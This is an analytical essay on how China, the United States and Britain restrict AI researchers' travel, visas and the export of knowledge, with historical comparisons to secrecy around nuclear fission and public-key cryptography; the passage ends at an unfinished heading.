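Bloomberg's sources did not name the agencies that decide. They did not know how many people the restrictions would cover or which jobs officials might add. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The published accounts also leave out how long approval takes, why officials refuse it and whether anyone can appeal.

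State-owned companies often hold the passports of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials, who must ask for them back before traveling abroad. Bloomberg did not report that private AI companies do this. If staff at private AI companies keep their passports, the government presumably relies on border officers to stop anyone who lacks approval.

Some engineers at private companies already had to report trips abroad to the authorities, but they didn't always need approval.

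### From advice to approval

China has restricted travel by some university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies for years. It extended these controls to private AI companies in stages, starting with informal advice. In February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？* (2026), the advice also covered US allies.

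In March 2026 Chinese authorities stopped two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving China. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Financial Times reported that officials imposed the bans while they investigated the sale. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, says the chief executive was one of those barred. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

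Officials barred the Manus founders outright from traveling abroad while investigating the company's sale, whereas researchers on the list may travel if they get approval. Bloomberg's sources said the wider restrictions weren't necessarily a response to Manus, although the sale had made officials more worried about losing technology and staff.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives whose work officials consider vital to national security now also need approval, even for short trips. etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026) summarises the report. Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the list, but they expected officials to keep adding names.

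Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that as far as he knew China had never before extended such limits to families. He may be mistaken, because HK01 reports that relatives of some nuclear scientists, university researchers and state executives have faced similar limits for years. If that is right, China extended an existing practice in September to the families of some private executives.

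### The September 2026 regulation

Premier Li Qiang signed a new regulation on leaving and entering China, which the state news agency Xinhua reported on 31 July in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The regulation has 19 articles and took effect on 15 September.

Under Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in the translation published by Sinocism, officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country on three grounds. One covers people who have used false travel documents or crossed the border illegally, and another covers people who have broken the law abroad in ways that endanger national security. The third covers citizens who break export-control, technology-trade or other rules "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security".

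Officials therefore have to identify a breach but don't have to show that it did harm. The Ministry of Commerce or another central government department makes the decision. Article 4 sets no time limit for a ban on the technology ground, while bans on the other two grounds last six months to three years.

Under Article 6, a department that bars someone from leaving must tell her in writing why and how she can challenge the decision. It can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI researcher is more likely than most people to fall under that exception, and she might learn of her ban only at the airport. Article 3 lets immigration officers ask any traveller about the purpose of her trip and demand documents or electronic data to support her answers.

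The regulation is probably not the legal basis for the approval system. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, write that the regulation creates no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. The listed researchers already needed approval months before it took effect, and nobody has suggested that they had broken export rules. The Manus bans also came before the regulation, so officials must have relied on some other power for those.

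CISTEC interprets Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who might threaten national security, even if they haven't broken export rules. The technology ground doesn't support that interpretation, because it requires a breach of those rules. But a researcher who can't see the reasons for her ban would find it hard to make that argument.

Asia Times (2026) described the regulation as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. The regulation can do that only if Chinese rules restrict the export of that know-how. In October, the government proposed restricting much more of it.

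### What the draft export list covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added some algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries. Of these, 23 concern AI; six would be complete bans and 17 would require licences. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains the proposed entries.

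The bans would cover AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code, and AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence. They would also cover models that companies train on what Chinese law calls "core data". A company would need a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and a licence for the core technology of any large model that meets one of these tests:

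- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights).
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The draft has a separate entry for models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. These models would need a licence whatever their size. The draft exempts data that anyone can lawfully obtain and, under further conditions, models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, combined important data and the 2 trillion parameters into a single test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk's detailed analysis, *MOFCOM's New Rules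 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), treat them as separate.

The difference matters because a model can be very large without using any important data. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek had none, though its next release could well be that large. No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the size test will probably cover more of the leading systems each year.

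A top-ten rank is much harder to predict. The ministries would consider public rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety, training efficiency and other measures, and they haven't said whose rankings count. A small model could need a licence because it ranked ninth on one specialised test.

The Chinese draft uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the repealed US control on model weights, but it would also cover source code, architecture design and techniques for more efficient training. Together, these make up much of what a researcher at an AI company knows.

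### Present status

The proposed bans and licence requirements were open for comment until 15 November, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide, posted on 17 November, still treats the list as a draft, but it relies on documents published by 17 October.

An interim registration requirement took effect immediately on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including under deals already in progress. This applies if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration. It argues that the provision on foreign control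 would cover another sale like that of Manus, even if the company being sold had moved its headquarters out of China.

Registration, which is distinct from a licence, seems to be quick so far. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeats the claim. The government had an obvious interest in publicising two easy cases, but the companies could hardly have finished within a week if officials had wanted to obstruct them.

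### Open research and use from abroad

The Ministry of Commerce told reporters how it plans to handle different kinds of transfer once the list is final. The technology site IT之家 reprinted its answers.

| What a Chinese company or its staff do with listed AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
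| Let foreign customers use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Put a lightweight version on customers' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Release new technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Do joint research using resources abroad, or help set international standards | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Run a model in the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
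| Give a foreign customer the weights to run independently | Export, with an ordinary licence |

The automatic licences would apply only to the entries that need licences, and not to the six bans.

China's position on remote use is the opposite of the one behind the US Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic. It suits Chinese companies, which can sell access to a model worldwide while keeping its weights at home. It would also let foreign safety testers test a restricted model over the internet without an export licence. If they needed the weights, for example to study the model's internals, the developer would have to apply for a licence.

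The Chinese draft's exemption for published research covers only technology that is already public, whereas the American one also protects manuscripts on their way to publication. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, but did not explain what happens when a researcher first describes a listed method in a paper. Officials may intend to treat this like an open-source release, and if so the final list should make that clear.

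ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final. Doing so gives every foreign rival access to the weights, so a ministry trying to protect a capability lead would presumably prefer that companies wait. This suggests that Beijing cares at least as much about keeping Chinese models popular abroad as about keeping their methods secret.

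### What a researcher abroad could say

Suppose the draft is in force and an engineer from a Beijing company has approval to attend a conference in Singapore. Her company has an unreleased model with 3 trillion parameters.

The draft covers technologies, so it probably wouldn't stop a Chinese researcher from telling a foreign researcher how well a model does on a mathematics test. Her contract or China's secrecy laws might still forbid it.

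If an engineer explains the training method that produced the score, she is passing on core technology of a listed model. It is less certain that a conversation counts as an export. Chinese technology-trade rules apply to transfers of secret know-how and to technical services, usually under a contract between companies. But ChinaTalk notes that the new registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. This may refer to open-source releases or to code that companies share within a group, but a cautious engineer would assume it could apply to her.

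If officials decided that she had exported the method without a licence and that this might endanger technological security, they could use Article 4 to bar her from leaving China again. An exit ban works only on someone who is in China, so she could avoid it by staying in Singapore, though her family might then be unable to join her. A Chinese citizen who works permanently in London would face the same risk on a visit home if she had told her London colleagues about a former Chinese employer's methods. Sharing what she had learned from her British employer would not be an export from China.

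The proposed ban on malicious-code techniques poses a particular problem for safety researchers. An engineer who found that a model could rewrite a virus to escape detection might want to show foreign colleagues how it did so. She could not get a licence if her explanation revealed the banned technique. It would be safer to tell them only that the model had this ability, but they would have to take her word for it or test the model themselves.

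The export list would apply only to certain technical details, but if officials refuse a researcher permission to leave China, she can't discuss anything in person with people abroad, even test scores and safety warnings that no export rule covers.

### Leaks, detention and poaching

According to HK01, the Wall Street Journal's sources gave two reasons for the 2025 advice. Officials feared that researchers abroad might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, and that a foreign government might detain them and use them as bargaining chips in US-China talks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested another motive to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian computing profession. He said that US companies were offering "sport star salaries" and that China naturally wanted to stop its best people from leaving.

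Fear of detention fits the original advice, which concerned the United States and its allies, but it doesn't explain why listed researchers should need approval for every foreign trip. Worries about leaks and poaching explain that better. Bloomberg's sources gave no specific reason for restricting families, but the most likely one seems to be preventing poaching, or emigration more generally, since few relatives would have technical knowledge to leak.

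In 2024, according to HK01, Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China transfers to the United States and three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Two people told Reuters that many senior engineers left instead for Chinese universities and companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. A foreign employer can't easily offer to move a researcher's whole household if the spouse and children need permission to leave.

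The main objection is that the restrictions will make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. Bloomberg also warned that engineers who want international careers may have to choose early between staying in China and going abroad. This risk seems serious because a student can't look up which job or discovery would lead officials to put her on the list, so the safest time to emigrate is before she has done anything important. Chinese researchers who are already abroad may hesitate to return for the same reason. Walsh joked that China had done well at attracting talent back, but that the trips home might now be "one way journeys".

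The people who leave early would take few secrets with them, because they haven't yet worked on the most advanced systems. The restrictions could therefore protect what Chinese companies know today but drive away some of the researchers they will need in a few years. It is too soon to tell how many will leave. China's growing AI industry gives graduates good reasons to stay, and the government is trying to attract young foreign scientists with a new visa. But foreign scientists who join a Chinese company may find that some of their most senior colleagues can't travel abroad with them to conferences.

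## Visas and travel rules in the United States and Britain

While China stops some of its AI researchers from leaving, the United States and Britain mostly control who comes in. Both check certain foreign scientists before they arrive, in case they learn something sensitive and take it home. US visa rules can also affect foreign researchers who already live in the country, because they may need a new visa to return from a trip abroad.

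### The US check for technology transfer

Most foreigners who want to study or work in the United States apply for a visa at an embassy or consulate, where a consular officer usually interviews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that they have no constitutional right to enter. Congress has given the State Department wide power to refuse them visas.

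A US consular officer can refuse a visa if he has reason to believe the applicant is coming to break or evade a law against exporting "goods, technology, or sensitive information". The State Department's *9 FAM 40.31 Notes*, part of the manual that officers follow, set out this ground for refusal. Export law doesn't cover published work or most open university research, so a student who joins an open project on language models shouldn't be breaking it. But the officer has to guess what she will do over several years, and he probably isn't an AI specialist.

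To help consular officers, the State Department keeps a Technology Alert List of sensitive fields. One of the list's aims is to "maintain U.S. advantages in certain militarily critical technologies", according to the department's *9 FAM 40.31 Exhibit I*. A State Department cable (2002) told officers that they needn't be experts in these fields but should listen for key words in an applicant's answers. They were first to ask whether the applicant planned doctoral, postdoctoral or other advanced work in a listed field. If the plans raised concerns about technology transfer, officers were to request a security advisory opinion from Washington, an extra check called Visas Mantis. They could also request one for an applicant whose field wasn't on the list.

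These documents date from 2000 to 2012, and the procedure may have changed since. *VISAS MANTIS and Implications for Trump's “Extreme Vetting”*, a page on the law firm site VisaServe, says that the department keeps the list and nearly all of the current instructions secret. An AI researcher therefore can't look up whether her subject will trigger a check.

During the check, the officer has to record her application as "refused", because the manual doesn't let him put it on hold. Undated guidance from SUNY ESF, a college in New York State, says the check generally takes one to seven months. Most courts that have considered the question allow applicants to sue over an unreasonable delay, but she generally can't challenge a final refusal in court.

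The United States rarely issues final visa refusals for espionage, sabotage or technology transfer. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* records 136 temporary visa applications that officers found ineligible on this ground in fiscal year 2024, down from 351 in 2022. By comparison, officers turned down about three million applications in 2024 because people hadn't shown that they qualified for a temporary visa. The count of 136 excludes anyone who gave up during a long check or never applied, so it probably understates how much the screening affects researchers.

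### Proclamation 10043

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. It bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visas because of where they have studied or worked and what they plan to study. It does not apply to undergraduates.

The proclamation covers people with certain links to an organisation that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* lists these links as funding, research, and current or past employment or study. It also says the ban applies only if the applicant's field would contribute to military-civil fusion.

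By September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). More recent totals are harder to find, but in fiscal 2024 officers found 1,102 applications for temporary visas ineligible under all presidential entry bans combined, so this proclamation accounted for at most that many.

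The proclamation doesn't name the organisations it covers. In 2021 a vice-provost at Cornell University wrote to the Secretary of State to complain about visa denials based on "unclear, localized interpretations". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily quoted her letter in *Students hit out at US visa refusals*.

In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that visa officers could use. It includes Alibaba and Baidu, and describes both as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with China's industry ministry. Alibaba has sued to get off the list. Chodorow Law Offices expects ties to listed companies to lead to visa refusals. If so, a student who once spent a summer working on Alibaba's shopping website might be unable to start a doctorate in a covered field at an American university.

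The proclamation doesn't apply to H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to take jobs in the United States. A former Alibaba employee whom it bars from a university could still apply to work at an AI company, where she would have much more access to unpublished methods. She might face a Visas Mantis check, and the company would need an export licence to share some technology with her. But the stricter rule for universities is odd if the aim is to protect a lead in AI.

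### Student and work visas in late 2026

The second Trump administration has made it riskier for foreign researchers to rely on a visa. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively" revoke the visas of some Chinese students (Ma and Binkley, 2025, *Marco Rubio says State Department will start to ‘aggressively’ revoke visas*). The Congressional Research Service says officials reportedly revoked over 100,000 visas of all kinds in the administration's first year. Officials can revoke a visa at any time, and a holder already in the country may then face deportation.

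The administration also wants to set a fixed period of stay for people on F and J visas, with a procedure for extending it. A federal judge paused the rule on 14 September 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*, so visa holders' status is unchanged for now.

Some nationalities face broader bans. In June 2025 Trump suspended visas for nationals of 12 countries, including Iran, with limited exceptions, and restricted them for seven more. He added more countries that December. Students already in the United States on valid visas can generally stay, but Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation* warns them that leaving "may carry significant risk" because they might not get back in. For an Iranian doctoral student, that risk can work much like an exit restriction.

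Applicants for H-1B visas have had to make their social media profiles public since December 2025. *A Better Way on Immigration*, from the American Immigration Lawyers Association, reports that consulates postponed some appointments until as late as April 2027, which stranded workers who had gone abroad to renew their visas.

The US State Department issued 46 per cent fewer student visas to Chinese applicants in May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank cited in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026) reported that the worldwide refusal rate for student visas reached its highest level in a decade.

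These figures cover every subject, and refusals explain only part of the fall. Cecilia Esterline, an immigration analyst quoted in the Daily Herald, said the data on visas issued in 2025 couldn't separate the effects of policy from those of falling demand. A talented Chinese student's decision to stay in Beijing keeps her from learning secrets at an American laboratory, but also from contributing to its work.

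### Britain's certificate for sensitive research

Britain requires some foreign researchers to get a certificate under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The Foreign Office runs the scheme to stop people from gaining knowledge that could help a programme for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. The scheme exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States and Japan but not China or India.

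The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics among the subjects that require a certificate for doctorates, research master's degrees and certain research jobs. Guidance from the University of Leeds puts computer security under software engineering. The list for taught master's degrees includes physics and several kinds of engineering but no computing subject. A Chinese student can therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate, but needs one to continue to a doctorate.

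The applicant must describe her research and give details of her previous studies, publications, funding and referees. The check is free and takes at least 30 working days, according to the FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. If the Foreign Office refuses, she can appeal, but she must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same research at the same institution. She also needs a new certificate if her project or main supervisor changes.

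Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) applies to employers only if they hold a licence to sponsor foreign students. An AI company that lacks this licence can hire a Chinese researcher to work on an unreleased model without an ATAS certificate, while a university must wait for the certificate before the same researcher can start a project it intends to publish. Researchers on a Global Talent visa don't need a certificate for research jobs. These exemptions may be reasonable for a scheme designed around weapons, but the scheme does little to protect the methods of British AI companies.

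Most applicants get an answer on time. Of the 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, 670, or about 2 per cent, took longer than 30 working days, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). The reply doesn't include the number of applications the Foreign Office refused.

Even a small share of late decisions can do a lot of harm, because university courses and research grants start on fixed dates. In the debate printed in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2026), the MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months. She said that some applicants had gone to other countries and that companies had withdrawn from university projects.

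One of her constituents, a Syrian academic at the University of St Andrews, was renewing his visa when his father died. Officials told him that if he left Britain he would have to start both the visa and ATAS applications again. He missed the funeral. The Foreign Office later sped up his case and finished the check within about 14 days.

### China's K visa

China restricts its own researchers but tries to attract foreign ones. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer or institution. Applicants for the American H-1B visa need an employer to sponsor them.

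The K visa makes it easier for a foreign researcher to come to China, but she can't tell from it what a Chinese company would let her see or publish.

### Leaving the United States

The United States does not generally require people to get permission to leave the country. But its citizens need a passport to travel abroad, and the government has sometimes used passports to control where they go.

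In the 1950s the State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent over his alleged Communist ties. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). It held that freedom to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress hadn't authorised the department to withhold passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

The Court was less protective in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living abroad, was campaigning to expose the agency's staff. The Court let the government revoke his passport under a regulation covering activities abroad that cause or are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy.

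Neither case suggests that the government can keep an AI researcher at home just because she knows how to train a powerful model. Under *Agee*, it would need to point to something she was doing abroad or was likely to do there. An engineer who announced that she would hand over her employer's model weights in Geneva might lose her passport, but one going there to present an approved paper almost certainly wouldn't. It is harder to predict what would happen to someone who wanted to warn a foreign regulator about a model's hacking abilities, because courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

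Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, people with U.S. security clearances must report private foreign travel in advance and generally get their agency's approval. They must also report certain contacts with foreigners. Someone who ignores these rules can lose her clearance and perhaps her job. Border officers don't check for approval, however, so she can still leave the country without it.

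It isn't clear how far the leading AI companies restrict where their staff travel. They have good reason to control what staff take with them, since carrying controlled files abroad counts as an export and a lost laptop could expose the company's source code.

### Conferences in several countries

AI conferences depend on people from many countries getting visas for the same week. NeurIPS, one of the largest, added a second site in Mexico City and an affiliated meeting in Europe in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). A user called root on a researchers' forum attributed the Mexican site to US visa problems and a lack of space in earlier years. According to the forum post, the site could hold only about 500 people, so it can't have helped many of those who were refused visas.

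NeurIPS moved its main site out of the United States for 2026. *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists Sydney as the main venue in December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. The organisers asked authors where they preferred to present, then assigned each paper to a location. Visa problems may not be the only reason for using three cities, since NeurIPS (2026) also mentions the conference's size and a wish to give people around the world fair access.

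Holding NeurIPS at three sites helps a researcher who can get a French visa but not an American one, though she still won't meet the people who go to Atlanta. It doesn't help someone whom the Chinese government won't allow to leave the country. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* leaves visa decisions to the host governments and warns that sanctions may also affect participation.

Visa refusals can also keep foreign researchers from meeting US legislators in person. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Reagan administration refused visas to several people whom members of Congress and others had invited to speak on matters of public concern. A foreign AI researcher could give evidence by video but might be reluctant to discuss sensitive test results over an ordinary connection.

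### Two authors and one paper

Two co-authors have had a paper accepted for the Sydney conference. One is a Chinese doctoral student at an American university. The other is a US citizen who works at an AI company and has a clearance for defence work. Their paper describes a way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning and contains nothing classified.

The student can leave the United States without the government's permission, though he needs an Australian visa. Returning is harder. If his US student visa is still valid, he can probably get back in, although a visa never guarantees entry. If it has expired, he can stay lawfully while he keeps his student status, but he needs a new visa to return after leaving. An officer who hears that he works on AI may request a Visas Mantis check, which could keep him away for months. If the officer links both his field and a former employer to military-civil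 fusion, Proclamation 10043 could keep him out, and he might never finish his degree.

His co-author has more to do before the trip. She must report her plans, get any approval her agency requires, and submit the talk for review if it might draw on classified work. If she forgets to report the trip, she could lose her clearance, but as a US citizen she would still have a right to return home.

In Sydney, the same US export rules would apply to what either researcher said about the research. The one who works at an AI company probably knows more that a rival would want, but travelling is riskier for the other. If his visa has expired, a careful supervisor would advise him to stay in the United States and let the company researcher give the talk.

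## What secrecy did in nuclear physics, cryptography and virology

Physicists, cryptographers and virologists have all had to decide whether to publish work that an enemy might use. In physics and cryptography, historians can now use opened archives and former insiders' accounts to compare what researchers withheld with what their rivals already had, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### The failed halt of 1939

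In December 1938 scientists in Europe discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was now in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. When he proposed this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

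Fermi dropped his opposition to delaying publication in March 1939, days after German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia. He asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers, which showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future work. Under Szilard's plan, researchers would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

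The only other group in the world doing a similar experiment, Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, refused. The team believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed by two refugees. It might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. The French had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly said a US laboratory had already announced their result.

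In April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with prompting officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But withholding it might only have delayed that research. Badash (1986), who studied press coverage of the discovery of fission, found that the prospect of an immensely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939.

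### The papers withheld from 1940

Szilard renewed his push for secrecy, starting with his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked *Physical Review* not to print it. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. The US government would not take charge of keeping the research secret. At a meeting of its uranium committee that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

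Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised it. In June he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on the subject. It let harmless papers through and showed sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would get credit. This partly addressed Szilard's concern, which he had raised with the government, that young physicists who give up publication make a sacrifice and deserve some compensation.

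The committee came too late to stop one important paper. In the 15 June issue of *Physical Review*, two Berkeley physicists described how uranium hit by neutrons turns into a new element, neptunium. This was the first step towards making plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had just worked out the remaining steps and, at Szilard's request, had delayed his own paper. The Berkeley physicists had not seen how their result related to fission. A reviewer who didn't know of Turner's paper might have missed the connection too.

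*Physical Review* finally published the withheld studies in 1946, according to APS News (2024). Their authors had waited up to six years.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The kind of reactor Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard, and their paper stayed unpublished.

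Weart thought this might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. If the Columbia number had been published, German physicists would have had reason to doubt Bothe's result. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the best-known of them, also blamed Bothe's experiment.

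Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that Bothe was largely right about the graphite he had. He put pure carbon's absorption cross section, which is roughly the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, at 7.5 millibarns. The modern value is about 3.2. But German industrial graphite contained a lot of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Corrected with modern data, the figure for Bothe's graphite, including its impurities, is 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor.

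A German colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged impurities in the sample, but called purer carbon "practically impossible to produce". Manufacturers make graphite from coke, which Germany badly needed for steel, and its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. The Americans succeeded because a company in Pennsylvania happened to be using an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and the government then gave the reactor's graphite priority over all other war production.

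The Columbia paper reported a cross section of 3.0, exactly what Heisenberg had predicted from theory. If it had appeared in 1940, German physicists would probably have suspected impurities sooner, but they still wouldn't have had the coke. The figure was also suspect. Park and colleagues think Fermi almost certainly got so low a value by mistake, and a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

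Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, gives another reason to doubt that the secret was decisive. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises his view that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists believed nobody could build a bomb in time for the war. On balance, withholding the number probably caused Germany some confusion but little else. The case for withholding Turner's plutonium paper seems stronger, because the paper described a route to a bomb that others might have missed.

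Germany's own secrecy may have harmed its nuclear programme. The army passed reports to scientists on a "need-to-know" basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's work on boron. The Americans had similar trouble. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe burned graphite within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities in the ash, and both found less than half of what they expected. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping with the smoke, but the graphite manufacturer's physicist told him this was unlikely. Both countries also kept using an inaccurate pre-war figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, and with so few people able to check the work, neither programme corrected it.

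### What Georgy Flerov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. American scientists did not respond to the discovery. Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet bomb project's leader, said this silence was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books.

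In 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume research.

Historians dispute the popular claim that this letter started the Soviet bomb program. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit spies, who reported soon after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were working on such a weapon, which made the Kremlin take more interest in its nuclear scientists. Even Scientific Russia adds that Flerov's recall from the front in 1943 followed confirmation from intelligence. His letter probably helped, but Stalin's government would have learned of the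 bomb without it.

His inference was still correct, and he made it without any leaked documents. Breit's committee could keep methods out of the journals, but anyone who knew the field could tell from the missing papers that the Americans thought the subject worth hiding.

### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

For centuries, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, as Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

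In Cocks's method the recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M. An eavesdropper who knows only N would have to find its prime factors, which takes impractically long if the primes are large enough. An engineer could memorise the method in a few minutes and would need only a computer to use it.

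Researchers outside GCHQ soon made the same discoveries. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a way of agreeing on a key that a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, had also devised. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the RSA method, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ began releasing its papers in December 1997. Diffie later accepted the agency's claim to have made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

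GCHQ therefore kept Ellis's idea secret for 27 years but had it to itself for only about six, and had Cocks's method to itself for less than four. After 1977 it was mainly hiding who had made the discoveries first. It's hard to say what Britain gained in the meantime, because Ellis declined to discuss any applications.

The public lost little only because other people repeated the work. The methods that Diffie and Hellman introduced are now the basis of most security protocols on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Researchers working in the open also tried ideas that GCHQ had missed. Ellis notes that one of them, based on a knapsack-packing puzzle, turned out to be weak.

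### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

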